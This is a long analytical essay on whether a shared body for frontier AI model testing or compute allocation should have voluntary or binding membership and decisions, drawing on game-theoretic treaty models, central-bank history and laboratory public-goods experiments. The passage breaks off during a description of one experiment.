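# Binding or voluntary participation in a shared body for AI compute or evaluation

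## What a shared body would decide, and what "binding" and "voluntary" mean

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI models among the most capable of their time. To train and run these models they need compute, or computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers proposed some form of shared body, an organisation through which competing companies, or the states they work in, would set common rules. Most of these plans concern testing models. Other plans, mainly from researchers, concern who gets compute and how fast its supply should grow.

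Whether a shared body can keep developers under one set of rules without compulsion depends on whether they join and whether members obey its decisions. Five developers might agree to put every new model through the same tests before release, while a sixth declines to take part. Or all six might join, but one might release a model even after the tests find a dangerous capability in it and the other five vote that the company should hold it back. A rule that settles either membership or obedience can leave the other open.

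### Testing models and allocating compute

A body that evaluates models has to write common tests, get its testers access to the models, and decide what happens when a model fails. The fullest public sketch of such a body is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Under his plan, a standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin. Developers would hand over these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyberattack and biology skills, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and in time write tests that developers had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Participation would be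 voluntary at first. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

Evaluators can get more access than a month with a finished model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed his company, Anthropic, to letting outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the resulting models. Test results can also have heavier consequences. Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June policy framework that frontier developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results.

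In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found that many would use test results to decide whether a developer could continue developing or deploying a model. They also reported that researchers did not know how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that rewording a prompt could change a model's score considerably. A low score can also be more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help to someone trying to make a weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous, since a novice may still be unable to use the answers. A false alarm matters more when the body is binding, because it stops a product, whereas a developer can dispute an advisory body's finding and carry on.

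Allocating compute means deciding which developers get chips, how many, and when. Compute is attractive to govern because it is hard to hide and hard to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects from an extremely concentrated supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

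Belfield would use that bottleneck to restrict access to chips. Only developers that submit to oversight could gather enough chips for a frontier training run, and only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced ones. Another design is a compute reserve, a public body that would buy advanced chips and release them at a rate it decides. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes leaving the chips with their owners, having auditors verify what each company uses them for, and capping the share that goes to research on stronger capabilities. All of these designs become less effective if developers learn to do much more with fewer chips or to train across many scattered sites, as Belfield concedes about his own scheme.

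Tests and chips also create different incentives. Once a body has written a good test, letting ten developers use it costs little more than letting two use it, but a chip can be in only one company's data centre. Members of a body that allocates chips will therefore have more to fight over and more reason to want a right of refusal. That body can also withhold chips from those who don't join. A testing body can offer only its reputation, unless a government requires developers to pass its test before they enter a market.

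### Joining and obeying

Participation is voluntary when each party decides whether to join and may leave. It is compulsory when a law makes the party a member regardless of its wishes. A decision is binding when a member must carry it out even if it voted against it, and advisory when a member may ignore it. Everyday usage blurs these two distinctions. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the document that the White House and leading AI companies released in October 2026 voluntary. This means that no company had to sign, but the word alone does not establish whether a company that has signed may later drop a promise.

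Four combinations are possible, and each has at least one real example.

| | Decisions are advisory | Decisions are binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Free to join** | Frontier Model Forum | The euro |
| **Compulsory** | The US Reserve Banks' conference of 1930 | The US Reserve Banks after 1935 |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that works on AI safety research and best practices, which its members can adopt or ignore. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No company has to apply, and the Forum admits only those that can show both frontier capability and a commitment to safety. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the only major frontier developer that was not a member in July 2026.

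A country has some choice about adopting the euro, but once it does, it must accept the common interest rate, even if its own central bank governor voted against it. European Union law obliges most member states to adopt the euro eventually, but Sweden has stayed out for decades by not completing the entry conditions. Federal law created the US Federal Reserve System, so none of its twelve regional Reserve Banks could decline to belong. In 1930 the banks met in a conference on buying and selling government securities, but each bank could refuse its recommendations. From 1935 the law obliged all of them to carry out the decisions of a central committee.

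Few people in the AI debate mention the combination of compulsory participation and advisory decisions, though it is a plausible outcome. One example would be a law that required every frontier developer to submit its models for testing, with publication of the results as the only consequence. The Hassabis plan starts with voluntary participation, then in one step makes the tests compulsory and uses their results to decide whether a model reaches the American market.

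Real arrangements also fall between the cells. If a body controls access to advanced chips, a developer may be legally free to stay out but unable to in practice. Participation can also be voluntary at one level and compulsory at another, as when a state freely chooses to sign a treaty and then compels every company on its territory to follow it. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to submit their models. Even if Congress made the tests compulsory, they would still be optional for a Beijing company with no American customers.

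The effect of making decisions binding also depends on the voting rule. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, surveyed 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and left open whether such a body should decide by consensus or by simple majority. Under consensus, no member has to carry out a decision that it opposed at the time, so binding force matters only when a member later changes its mind. Under majority voting, it also determines whether outvoted members must carry out decisions they opposed from the start.

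Any arrangement in the table could also include opt-outs or a right to leave. An opt-out lets a member stay outside one rule or decision while remaining in the wider arrangement. A developer might accept common biological tests but refuse a cap on its training compute. The right to leave ends membership altogether, and its force depends on what the member would lose. A company that resigns from a testing club after losing a vote gives up some reputation and perhaps some shared research. If the club also supplied its chips, resignation could end its chances of training a competitive model. When members lose little by leaving, a binding decision holds them only while obeying it is less damaging than resigning, which may not be very long in a dispute over a major product.

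### What fragmentation costs, and what centralising costs

Fragmentation is the splitting of one field among separate regimes with different rules, so that parties can choose the laxest. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines it more neutrally as a patchwork of institutions that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all wanted one system, with the United States setting its terms, rather than a patchwork of US state regimes or rival national ones.

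If two bodies test for the same danger in different ways, a model can pass one test and fail the other, leaving governments and customers with no easy way to tell which result to believe. Having several bodies is also expensive. Each has to hire from the same small pool of machine-learning experts, and poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to attend all the meetings. The most serious harm for safety is forum shopping, in which a party picks the venue that suits it or sets up a new one. For example, a developer whose model failed one body's test could take it to a less strict body.

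Forum shopping tends to favour the powerful. Cihon and colleagues describe how developed countries moved the subject of intellectual property from a United Nations trade body to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. But forum shopping can also help a stalled campaign, as when opponents of landmines left a slow forum for another and got a treaty that banned the weapons.

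The general case for a single body rests partly on its power. Once the World Trade Organization existed, negotiators of environmental treaties began to avoid trade measures because they feared conflicting with its rules. No organization had comparable authority over the environmental treaties. One result was that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct this.

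But Cihon and colleagues point out that large bodies are slow. Nineteen countries needed 8 months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months in the round of talks that began in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. A central body can also be brittle, because it gives lobbyists a single target and one failure can put many issues at risk. However, powerful parties can also capture a system split among many bodies, since they are the ones who can afford to send people to every forum.

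The objection most relevant to binding power is that strict rules keep parties out, so widening membership means weakening the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for national pledges with few legal duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Every other party got a weaker agreement, and the United States later withdrew anyway. One possible solution is to start with the few parties whose conduct matters most and offer them separate agreements on separate subjects. Cihon and colleagues do not take a side. They think a well-designed central body could do better than a patchwork, but that locking in a bad one could be worse.

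Their evidence consists of historical cases, nearly all involving states, that illustrate the trade-offs but don't show how often each occurs. A body for frontier developers would be much smaller. Belfield thinks governance could focus on five to ten companies, which is closer to the number of participants in the 1947 tariff talks than in the 1986 talks. Having fewer participants helps, but perhaps not enough, because Cihon and colleagues also expect slow negotiations wherever a few parties have very unequal stakes in a technology and know much more about it than the rest, and AI fits that description fairly well.

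### Free riding against speed and restraint

Advocates of binding power worry above all about free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. A developer that delays a model for a month of extra testing bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone shares the gain in safety. If four developers wait and a fifth does not, the fifth wins customers and still benefits from the other four's caution. The four may expect this and decide not to wait, even if all five would prefer that everyone waited. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei concludes that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow the pace, because regulation reaches those that will not cooperate.

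His own conduct suggests a limit to the argument. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, although it also called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Free riding is most serious where restraint requires a large sacrifice. Admitting inspectors is a burden for a company, but a far smaller one than giving up a training run, so a purely voluntary body might manage common testing but fail to get companies to limit their training.

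A voluntary body can start sooner because it needs only its founders' consent. In The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, people familiar with the matter said that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Members of such a body can also agree to change its tests without new legislation. Its mistakes do less damage because doubters can stay out, so a bad rule affects only those who accepted it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei favours some government action but warns that it can coerce people who doubt the risks and who may turn out to be right.

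The last argument for voluntary participation, that it concentrates less power, is weaker than the others. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a critique of Amodei's plan in The American Conservative, argues that heavy rules would stifle new companies and protect established ones. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, similarly want to avoid any regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a small set of companies. But a private club of the three largest developers could also concentrate power, with no legislature or court overseeing it. Voluntary participation spreads power only if a developer that stays out can still buy chips and sell its models.

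### Why compare with central banks

Central banks have argued for more than a century about whether to join shared systems and obey their decisions, and they left records of who voted for what, who refused and what happened next. Their problem resembles the one AI developers face. Reserves of gold and credit were scarce, as advanced chips are now. One bank's decisions affected others, since a panic in one region could drain money from its neighbours. Members also had their own interests, and a regional bank with ample reserves did not always want to spend them on another region's crisis. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators.

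The comparison with a central bank fails on supply. A modern central bank can create money at will, so it can help one member in an emergency without taking anything from the rest. A compute body would need funding to buy chips from manufacturers, and would then have to wait for delivery. Any chips it gave to one developer would be unavailable to the others.

The members would also differ. Central banks answer to states, under laws that define their duties, and the Reserve Banks were not trying to take one another's customers. AI developers, by contrast, are rival firms with investors to satisfy. Each has a commercial reason to hide what it is working on and to leave if a common rule makes it lose a lead, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break competition law. Even public banks with a shared legal duty have refused to act together, and rival companies are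 unlikely to find it easier. The central banks that did secure obedience had the authority of a state or a treaty behind them, which a club of developers would lack.

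## Formal models of who joins, who stays out and who can be outvoted

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Since the 1990s economists have used it to work out how many countries will join a treaty when nobody can force them to. The same reasoning applies to companies if it is used with some care.

### Matching the others and holding back

A common test format is the easy case for voluntary participation. If most developers report their biology results in one format, a company that uses another makes its models hard to compare and gains nothing by it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by doing what the others do. Developers may quarrel over whose format to adopt, but each would rather share a rival's format with everyone else than use its own alone, so nobody needs to enforce the format once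 they have settled on one.

Restraint in training is harder because it invites free riding. It is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by continuing whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone held back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models behave in such situations, classifies standard-setting as a coordination game and capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (2000) complains that people routinely miss this difference. They notice that many international problems are coordination games, which countries can solve without an enforcer, and conclude that cooperation in general is not very difficult.

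*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies the dilemma to two profit-maximising AI companies. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between a full stop and its top speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Even if safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can, it remains an equilibrium for both to race at top speed, meaning that neither gains by slowing down alone.

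Cooperation would be easier if everyone knew the threshold for catastrophe. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a catastrophe that everyone expects above 2°C of warming and that the world can avoid only if large emitters such as China and the United States cut their emissions. A large emitter that expects enough others to cut will then want to cut too, since its own cuts help prevent the catastrophe. If the emitters don't know the threshold, the dilemma returns. AI developers don't know at what level of capability a model becomes uncontrollable, so they can't rely on a known threshold to resolve the dilemma.

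A shared body will often face both kinds of game over the same test. Agreeing on how to run the test is a coordination problem, but a member that withholds a model for failing it makes a sacrifice for the benefit of others. Voluntary participation could work smoothly for years and first run into serious difficulty when a member's flagship model fails.

### Ten developers and a club of four

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett studied treaties that no third party enforces. He modeled them as self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, and found that they can achieve little when many countries share the resource. His simpler version of the model, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), requires only arithmetic.

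In a model with ten identical developers, each one that restrains itself gives up 3.5 units and provides a benefit of 1 unit to every developer, including itself. The benefits total 10 units, but the developer that restrains itself has a net loss of 2.5. Without an agreement, no developer restrains itself and they all get zero.

Suppose some of them form a club whose members decide together what is best for them jointly, and then keep their word. In a club of *k* members that restrain themselves, each member gets *k* − 3.5. With three members this is −0.5, so a club of three would not restrain itself. With four it is 0.5, so a club of four would. The six outsiders get the same four units of benefit without restraining themselves, so each of them gets 4.

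A club of four is also stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to zero. If a fifth developer joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. Larger clubs lose members because each member gains by leaving. In a club of ten, each developer gets 6.5, but one that leaves while the other nine keep restraining themselves gets 9. With the stable club of four, the ten developers gain 26 in total, of which 24 goes to the outsiders, compared with 65 under full participation.

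The missing 39 units in this example are entirely due to developers that never signed, and no developer has broken a promise. Each of them wants the club to exist and wants the others to join. Barrett adds that if the players choose one after another, the early ones stay out and the last four have to join, so a developer has reason to announce early and publicly that it will not take part.

More developers join the club when restraint costs more. If restraint costs 9.5 instead of 3.5, members of any club smaller than ten would lose by joining, so all ten join, but together they gain only 5. If restraint costs 1.5, two developers are enough to gain from restraining themselves, and the other eight stay out. The total gain is then 17 out of a possible 85. Barrett's general result is that full participation by a large number of players can be sustained only where the gains from it are small.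 A shared body that includes every major developer may have got them all to join by asking for very little.

Dealing with one another year after year does not solve the problem for ten developers. They could agree that if any one of them stops restraining itself, everyone stops. But once one had defected, the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing to restrain themselves and nothing by carrying out the threat, so they would talk it over and continue. Barrett requires that the players who have to inflict a punishment should not all prefer to drop it. Under that condition, with these payoffs, at most four players can sustain full restraint, however often they meet.

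Barrett used the same model to address a dispute about why countries comply with treaties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued that countries generally comply without needing sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that countries comply because they avoid treaties that would demand much of them. Barrett assumed that every signatory complies and found that, in a case like that of the ten developers, this assumption does not increase the cooperation they can sustain. The harshest punishment members can impose on a cheat is to treat it as if it had left, so a threat that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating. This works only if the other members can detect the cheating, and Barrett's model assumes they always can.

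### Drawing in the other six

Once the club has four members, an outsider loses 2.5 units by joining, regardless of how many others have joined. A members-only benefit worth more than 2.5 units would therefore make joining worthwhile for every outsider and raise the total to 65. Providing it to ten developers would take a little over 25 units, less than the 39 that the larger club adds, so it would be worth funding if someone could raise the money.

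A smaller benefit may achieve nothing or do harm. If every member receives 2 units just for belonging, the club stays at four. If the body gives the 2 units only to members that restrain themselves, the cost of restraint falls to 1.5, and the club shrinks to two for the reason given above. The total, not counting the benefit, drops from 26 to 13. The club of four held together because each member knew that the others would stop restraining themselves if it left. With the subsidy, the other three would continue.

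Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers have suggested a joint international laboratory, which would pool money and talent, as a reason for states to sign a safety treaty. Safety findings from such a laboratory would make a poor reward, however, because withholding them from outsiders makes the outsiders' models more dangerous, whereas withholding chips does not.

A penalty on outsiders encourages joining just as a benefit for members does, but if everyone joins, nobody has to impose it. The Montreal Protocol threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and Barrett credits that threat with deterring free riders. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, in which countries in a climate agreement would give one another trade benefits denied to outsiders. But a trade restriction also hurts the members that impose it. A chipmaker,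 for instance, would have to turn away a large customer. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

If the members impose the penalty themselves, its size depends on how many members there are. If each member can reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.4 units by refusing to deal with it, six members impose a penalty of 2.4 and an outsider still prefers to stay out, but with seven the penalty is 2.8 and the remaining three would rather join. The club can now settle at four members or at ten, depending on what developers expect of one another. Joining has become a coordination game, although restraint is still a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett finds the same combination in treaties with trade sanctions.

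Negotiators often use a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only once a stated number of parties have joined. Harstad (2006) notes in *Flexible Integration* that all but 9 of the 297 environmental treaties Barrett listed had such a clause. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for 55 percent of emissions ratified it, which at one point made Russia's decision decisive.

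In the example, a clause that cancels the agreement unless all ten developers join is not believable. If the clause held, each developer would join, because it would get 6.5 by joining and zero by refusing. But if nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine get 5.5 each if they drop the clause and go ahead, and nothing if they honour it. The tenth can see this, so it holds out and collects 9. A clause requiring four members is believable, because three would abandon the agreement, but four would have joined without the clause.

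The clause is more useful alongside a penalty. If the agreement starts only when eight developers have signed, a developer can sign early without the risk of having to restrain itself alongside only a few others. Once eight have joined, the penalty is heavy enough to keep them in and bring in the last two. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, and takes this as a sign that the clause usually helps countries coordinate but does little to deter free riders.

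Conditional promises run into a similar difficulty. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that each promise to match a multiple of the other's emission cuts, which gives both a reason to cut more. Each country sets its own promise, so the scheme is voluntary at the start, but the promise has to bind afterwards. If both countries can break their promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and both emit as much as they would without the scheme.

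### Exempting some or exempting anyone

So far, restraint has cost each of the ten developers 3.5. If the cost rises to 12 for three of them, perhaps because they have just borrowed heavily to build data centres, then restraint by any of those three does more harm than good, because it is worth only 10 to the group.

| Rule | Each low-cost developer gets | Each high-cost developer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
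| All ten must restrain themselves | 6.5 | −2 | 39.5 |
| The three high-cost developers are exempt | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| Anyone may opt out | 0.5 for four members, 4 for three outsiders | 4 | 26 |

Whether an opt-out helps or hurts depends on who can use it. Limiting it to the three raises the total by 6 compared with binding everyone. If everyone can opt out, the total falls by nearly half, because three of the low-cost developers also do so and the club is back to four members.

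Each of the seven gets 3 more units if the body binds everyone than if it exempts the three, so in a simple vote they would bind everyone, seven to three. Each of the three would then get −2, which is worse than no agreement, and would leave if they could. They could leave if participation were voluntary, and in this case that is the better result. If participation were compulsory, they would have to accept a decision under which they lose 27 units in total and the majority gains 21.

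A limited opt-out can fail because developers know their own costs and the body does not. A low-cost developer that claims to be a high-cost one raises its payoff from 3.5 to 6 if the other six keep participating. If enough low-cost developers do this, the limited opt-out becomes an open one. Auditors can count a company's chips, but they have no good way to check how much money it would lose by letting a rival get ahead.

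One remedy is to charge for the exemption. At a price of 5 units, for example, the seven would rather restrain themselves, because they would lose a net 2.5 by doing so, and the three would rather pay, because they would lose a net 11 by restraining themselves. Nobody has to prove anything, and the total is still 45.5 if the money goes to some useful purpose. But the charge works only if the body can collect it from developers that take no part in the restraint, including any that resign to avoid it.

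### Thresholds for going ahead and for binding everyone

Harstad looked for the general conditions under which a club should let its members choose. In his model some members want to take a project further and others do not. Let *h* be the gap in value between the keenest member and the most reluctant, *e* the spillover that each participant enjoys if everyone takes part, and *q* the strength of the same spillover for those who stay out. Voluntary participation beats an all-or-nothing majority vote if

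*h*(*h* + 4*q*)/4 > *e*(*h* + 3*q*).

Letting each member decide for itself is the better rule only if the members differ a great deal. *h* must be more than about 3.5 times *e* if outsiders enjoy the spillover in full, so that *q* equals *e*, and more than 4 times *e* if they get none of it. Spillovers to outsiders count in favour of voluntary participation, even though they encourage free riding, because Harstad adds up everyone's welfare, including that of free riders.

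This leaves the question open for AI. Restraint in training has large spillovers, which favours binding everyone. But its cost probably varies widely between a company with one product and a company with a dozen other businesses, which favours letting each company choose whether to join.

Harstad's main result is that a club can usually do better than either extreme by setting two thresholds. If the number of members who want to take part is below the minimum, nobody may go ahead. If it is above a second, higher threshold, everyone must take part. In between, each member chooses. A larger spillover calls for a higher minimum and a lower threshold for compulsion. Greater differences between members call for the opposite.

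In the example with three high-cost developers, a minimum of seven participants is enough to reach 45.5. Each low-cost developer knows that there will be no restraint if it stays out, so all seven take part and the other three don't. The body only needs to know how many developers have low costs, not which ones. But the rule has to forbid six willing developers from going ahead without the seventh, and the six would each gain 2.5 by ignoring it. Harstad assumes that somebody enforces this ban, and a club of rivals would need an outside enforcer.

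Members who already know their own costs will vote to compel the rest more often than is good for the group, as the seven did above. Harstad therefore wants clubs to fix their thresholds early, before members know which side of later disputes they will be on. Developers will find this harder if they wait until one of them has a clear lead.

### Majority votes with no one to enforce them

Harstad assumes that outvoted members comply. Maggi and Morelli (2003) drop that assumption in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. In their model, members vote on a series of proposals, each of which works only if every member carries it out. An outvoted member complies only if it would lose more from reduced cooperation later than it would gain by refusing.

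In a small example, a proposal brings each of three developers 10 units if all three follow it. Following it costs each developer either 5 or 16, with equal chances, and only that developer knows which. When two face the low cost and one faces the high cost, their combined net gain from the proposal is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4. Before they know their costs, all three should therefore prefer majority voting, which gives each an average net gain of 1.125 per proposal, to a unanimity rule, which gives 0.625.

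But the outvoted developer can save 6 immediately by refusing. If a refusal ends the cooperation for good, obeying is worthwhile only for a developer that values each coming decision at 84 percent or more of the one before it. In the model, less patient members can't sustain the best majority rule, and requiring a larger majority doesn't help, because an outvoted member still saves the same 6 by refusing. The best rule they can sustain is unanimity, under which nobody has to act against its own interest.

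Maggi and Morelli predict that majority voting should be more common in organisations that decide often and have a stable membership with similar preferences. Where some issues have higher stakes than others, members whose patience falls within a certain range will decide technical questions by majority and sensitive ones by unanimity. The European Union does roughly that, reserving unanimity for matters such as foreign policy and the admission of new members. Side payments to the losers widen the range in which majority rule survives, although members may then vote against a proposal they like in the hope of compensation.

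A body for AI developers could therefore probably decide test formats by majority without outside enforcement. It would have much more trouble deciding by majority whether a member may release a model. A developer that expects the next model or two to settle the race puts little value on cooperation five years from now, so it fails the patience condition when the stakes are highest.

Maggi and Morelli concede that a permanent breakdown is not a very believable punishment, since the members would soon want to start again, and they suggest expelling the offender instead. Expulsion works as a punishment in their model because non-participants get none of the benefit. Among Barrett's ten developers, it would be a reward, because the expelled company could stop restraining itself and still benefit from the others' restraint. A body that relies on expulsion therefore also needs a members-only benefit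 to take away.

### How a common policy limits membership

Who joins a body depends partly on how it will vote later. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, modelled countries that differ in how much they want to spend on something that also benefits their neighbours. Union members all follow one policy, chosen by majority vote, which is the policy the median member prefers. Countries with preferences close to that member's join, and those at the extremes stay out, even though their joining would have spread the benefits further. When the spending benefits neighbours more, the union is larger or stays the same size.

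They also compared a union that leaves its powers open with one that commits beforehand to a short list of common policies. Once the open-ended union exists, its middle member wants to bring everything under common control. Outsiders foresee this and stay out. The union with the short list is at least as large, and a majority of its own members prefer it. Similarly, a developer willing to accept common biology tests may refuse to join a body that it suspects will later vote itself control over compute.

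They also model a floor, where the union sets a minimum and members may do more. A common minimum of testing before release would be an example. The middle member votes for a lower floor than the level it would choose if all members had to do the same amount, because it knows that the keenest members will go further on their own and that it will benefit. Cautious developers that announce they will always test more than the rules require could therefore end up with weaker rules for everyone else.

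The model also covers unions in which some members act together on a policy while others opt out. Such a union is at least as large as the open-ended union and the one with the short list. Countries with extreme preferences favor this, but it may hurt the median member, whose vote would otherwise have decided the policy for every member.

### Fines that deter cheating and joining

In Barrett's model, players can see what everyone does, but a developer might carry out a forbidden training run in secret. A simple model that an amateur posted on an online forum in 2026 treats joining and obeying as a single decision. The developer chooses between joining and following the rules, joining and cheating, and staying out, which is assigned a value of zero.

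In the author's illustrative numbers, membership is worth 0.48, and following the rules reduces that by 0.20. A cheat avoids that reduction and gains a further 0.35, but loses 0.10 by hiding the cheating. The body has a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat and a 6 percent chance of wrongly punishing an honest member. The fine must be at least 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02, for honesty to beat cheating. It must be no more than 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67, for honest membership to beat staying out. A heavier fine deters cheats, but it also discourages honest developers from joining, because they may be fined by mistake.

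The range of fines that deter cheating without driving out honest developers shrinks quickly as mistakes become more common. If the body wrongly punishes honest members 20 percent of the time, the fine has to be at least 1.5 to deter cheating and at most 1.4 to keep honest developers in, so no fine does both. Better detection deters cheating without punishing more honest members. A body that fines developers based on test results would have to worry about wrongful fines, because a model's score can depend heavily on the wording of a prompt. Counting chips may produce fewer false alarms.

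The forum model makes joining look easier than it is, because outsiders always get zero while members gain more from belonging as the body covers more of the industry. In Barrett's example, outsiders also gain from wider coverage, which is why they stay out. The forum model therefore describes a body whose main benefits, such as access to a market, go only to its members.

### Real payoffs, trust and unequal players

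All the numbers above are invented. Nobody has measured what a month's delay costs a frontier developer or how much it improves safety, and the results are sensitive to both. With a cost of 3.5, the stable club has four members whether there are ten developers or five, but it secures 26 of a possible 65 units when there are ten and 6 of a possible 7.5 when there are five. Since probably five to ten companies matter, free riding could be anything from a minor problem to the main one.

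*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that having few laboratories also makes it easier to find partners and notice violations. But each deal still has to be negotiated and verified, and before signing, the companies have to put it in writing without giving away commercial secrets.

Barrett warned against carelessly applying his results to companies. Firms can't negotiate openly where the law forbids them to cooperate. Where the law allows it, they can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so their agreement need not enforce itself. A contract would solve the problem of members breaking their word, but it would not make any firm sign. Nor would it make the clause requiring all ten to sign credible, because nine signatories could amend the contract if they all wanted to.

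The players in these models also care only about their own payoffs. Real developers employ people with strong views about safety, and some companies may be willing to hold back as long as most of the others do. *Earth stewardship* notes that if countries felt that way about the climate, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Experiments, rather than equations, are needed to find out how people actually behave when they face such choices.

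The assumption that the players are alike probably fits AI worst. If one developer is far ahead, its restraint may matter more than all the others' combined, and a club of four that leaves it out achieves little. Maggi and Morelli suspected, without working it out, that an organisation with some very powerful members would do best to give them a veto, because those members would lose less if the organisation broke up.

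*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether a state that leads the race would sign a treaty with its rival. That depends on how likely the leader is to win without the treaty, how much it values winning, and how likely it thinks the race is to end in disaster for both. Even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might sign under plausible assumptions. If the leader would not accept an equal split, the trailing state can offer it better terms.

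## Laboratory experiments on joining and enforcing

Economists test such predictions by having volunteers play the public goods game for points they later exchange for cash. In a typical version, each of four players receives 20 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. A point in the pot earns the group 1.6 points but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so each player does best by keeping everything. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 points. If one keeps everything while the other three give everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

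People contribute more at first than the theory predicts, but most of them later stop contributing. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) ran this version in Amsterdam for *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, and the average contribution fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the twentieth. Experimenters then add ways of joining, voting and punishing to see which keep contributions up.

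### Moving to the group with sanctions

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people in seven groups of 12 choose between two versions of the game in each of 30 rounds. In one version, players had no way to punish free riders. In the other, they could spend points to reward or punish one another after seeing what everyone had given. Each point spent on punishment took three from its target.

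In the first round, only 37 percent of participants chose the version of the game with sanctions, and they earned less than the rest, 39 points against 44. By the last round, 93 percent had switched to it. They gave 19 of their 20 points on average and earned 51, while the few who stayed out gave 3 and earned 42. It was enough that about a fifth of the high contributors paid to punish the low ones, without any outside authority.

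Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The result held by all their criteria in five of the cities. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, members did not clearly earn more than outsiders, and in Oxford only 64 percent of players chose sanctions in the last round.

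But this design made joining attractive, because each version had its own pot and people who stayed out got nothing from the members' contributions. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) surveys 39 experiments and separates those with this feature from those in which outsiders share the benefit. A body that supplies chips to its members resembles the Gürerk experiment, while one that restrains training is closer to the second group, since everyone enjoys the extra safety.

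### Refusing to leave a free rider outside

Kosfeld and colleagues ran an experiment with 164 subjects, 88 of whom could form an organisation within their group of four. In each of 20 rounds, players announced whether they were willing to take part. Those who were willing learned how many they were and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required all of them to agree. Members then had to contribute all their points and split a small running cost. Outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked and still shared in the benefits.

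With the pot multiplied by 1.6, an organisation of three gives each member a little over 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. Three players who care only about their own earnings should therefore form one and let the fourth collect 44 points, just as Barrett's club of four tolerates six free riders. But when exactly three subjects were willing to join, they went ahead only 23 percent of the time, and 79 of the 95 organisations that formed included all four players. In another version the experimenters multiplied the pot by 2.6, so that even two members would gain. Pairs went ahead 38 percent of the time, and 90 of 132 organisations included everyone.

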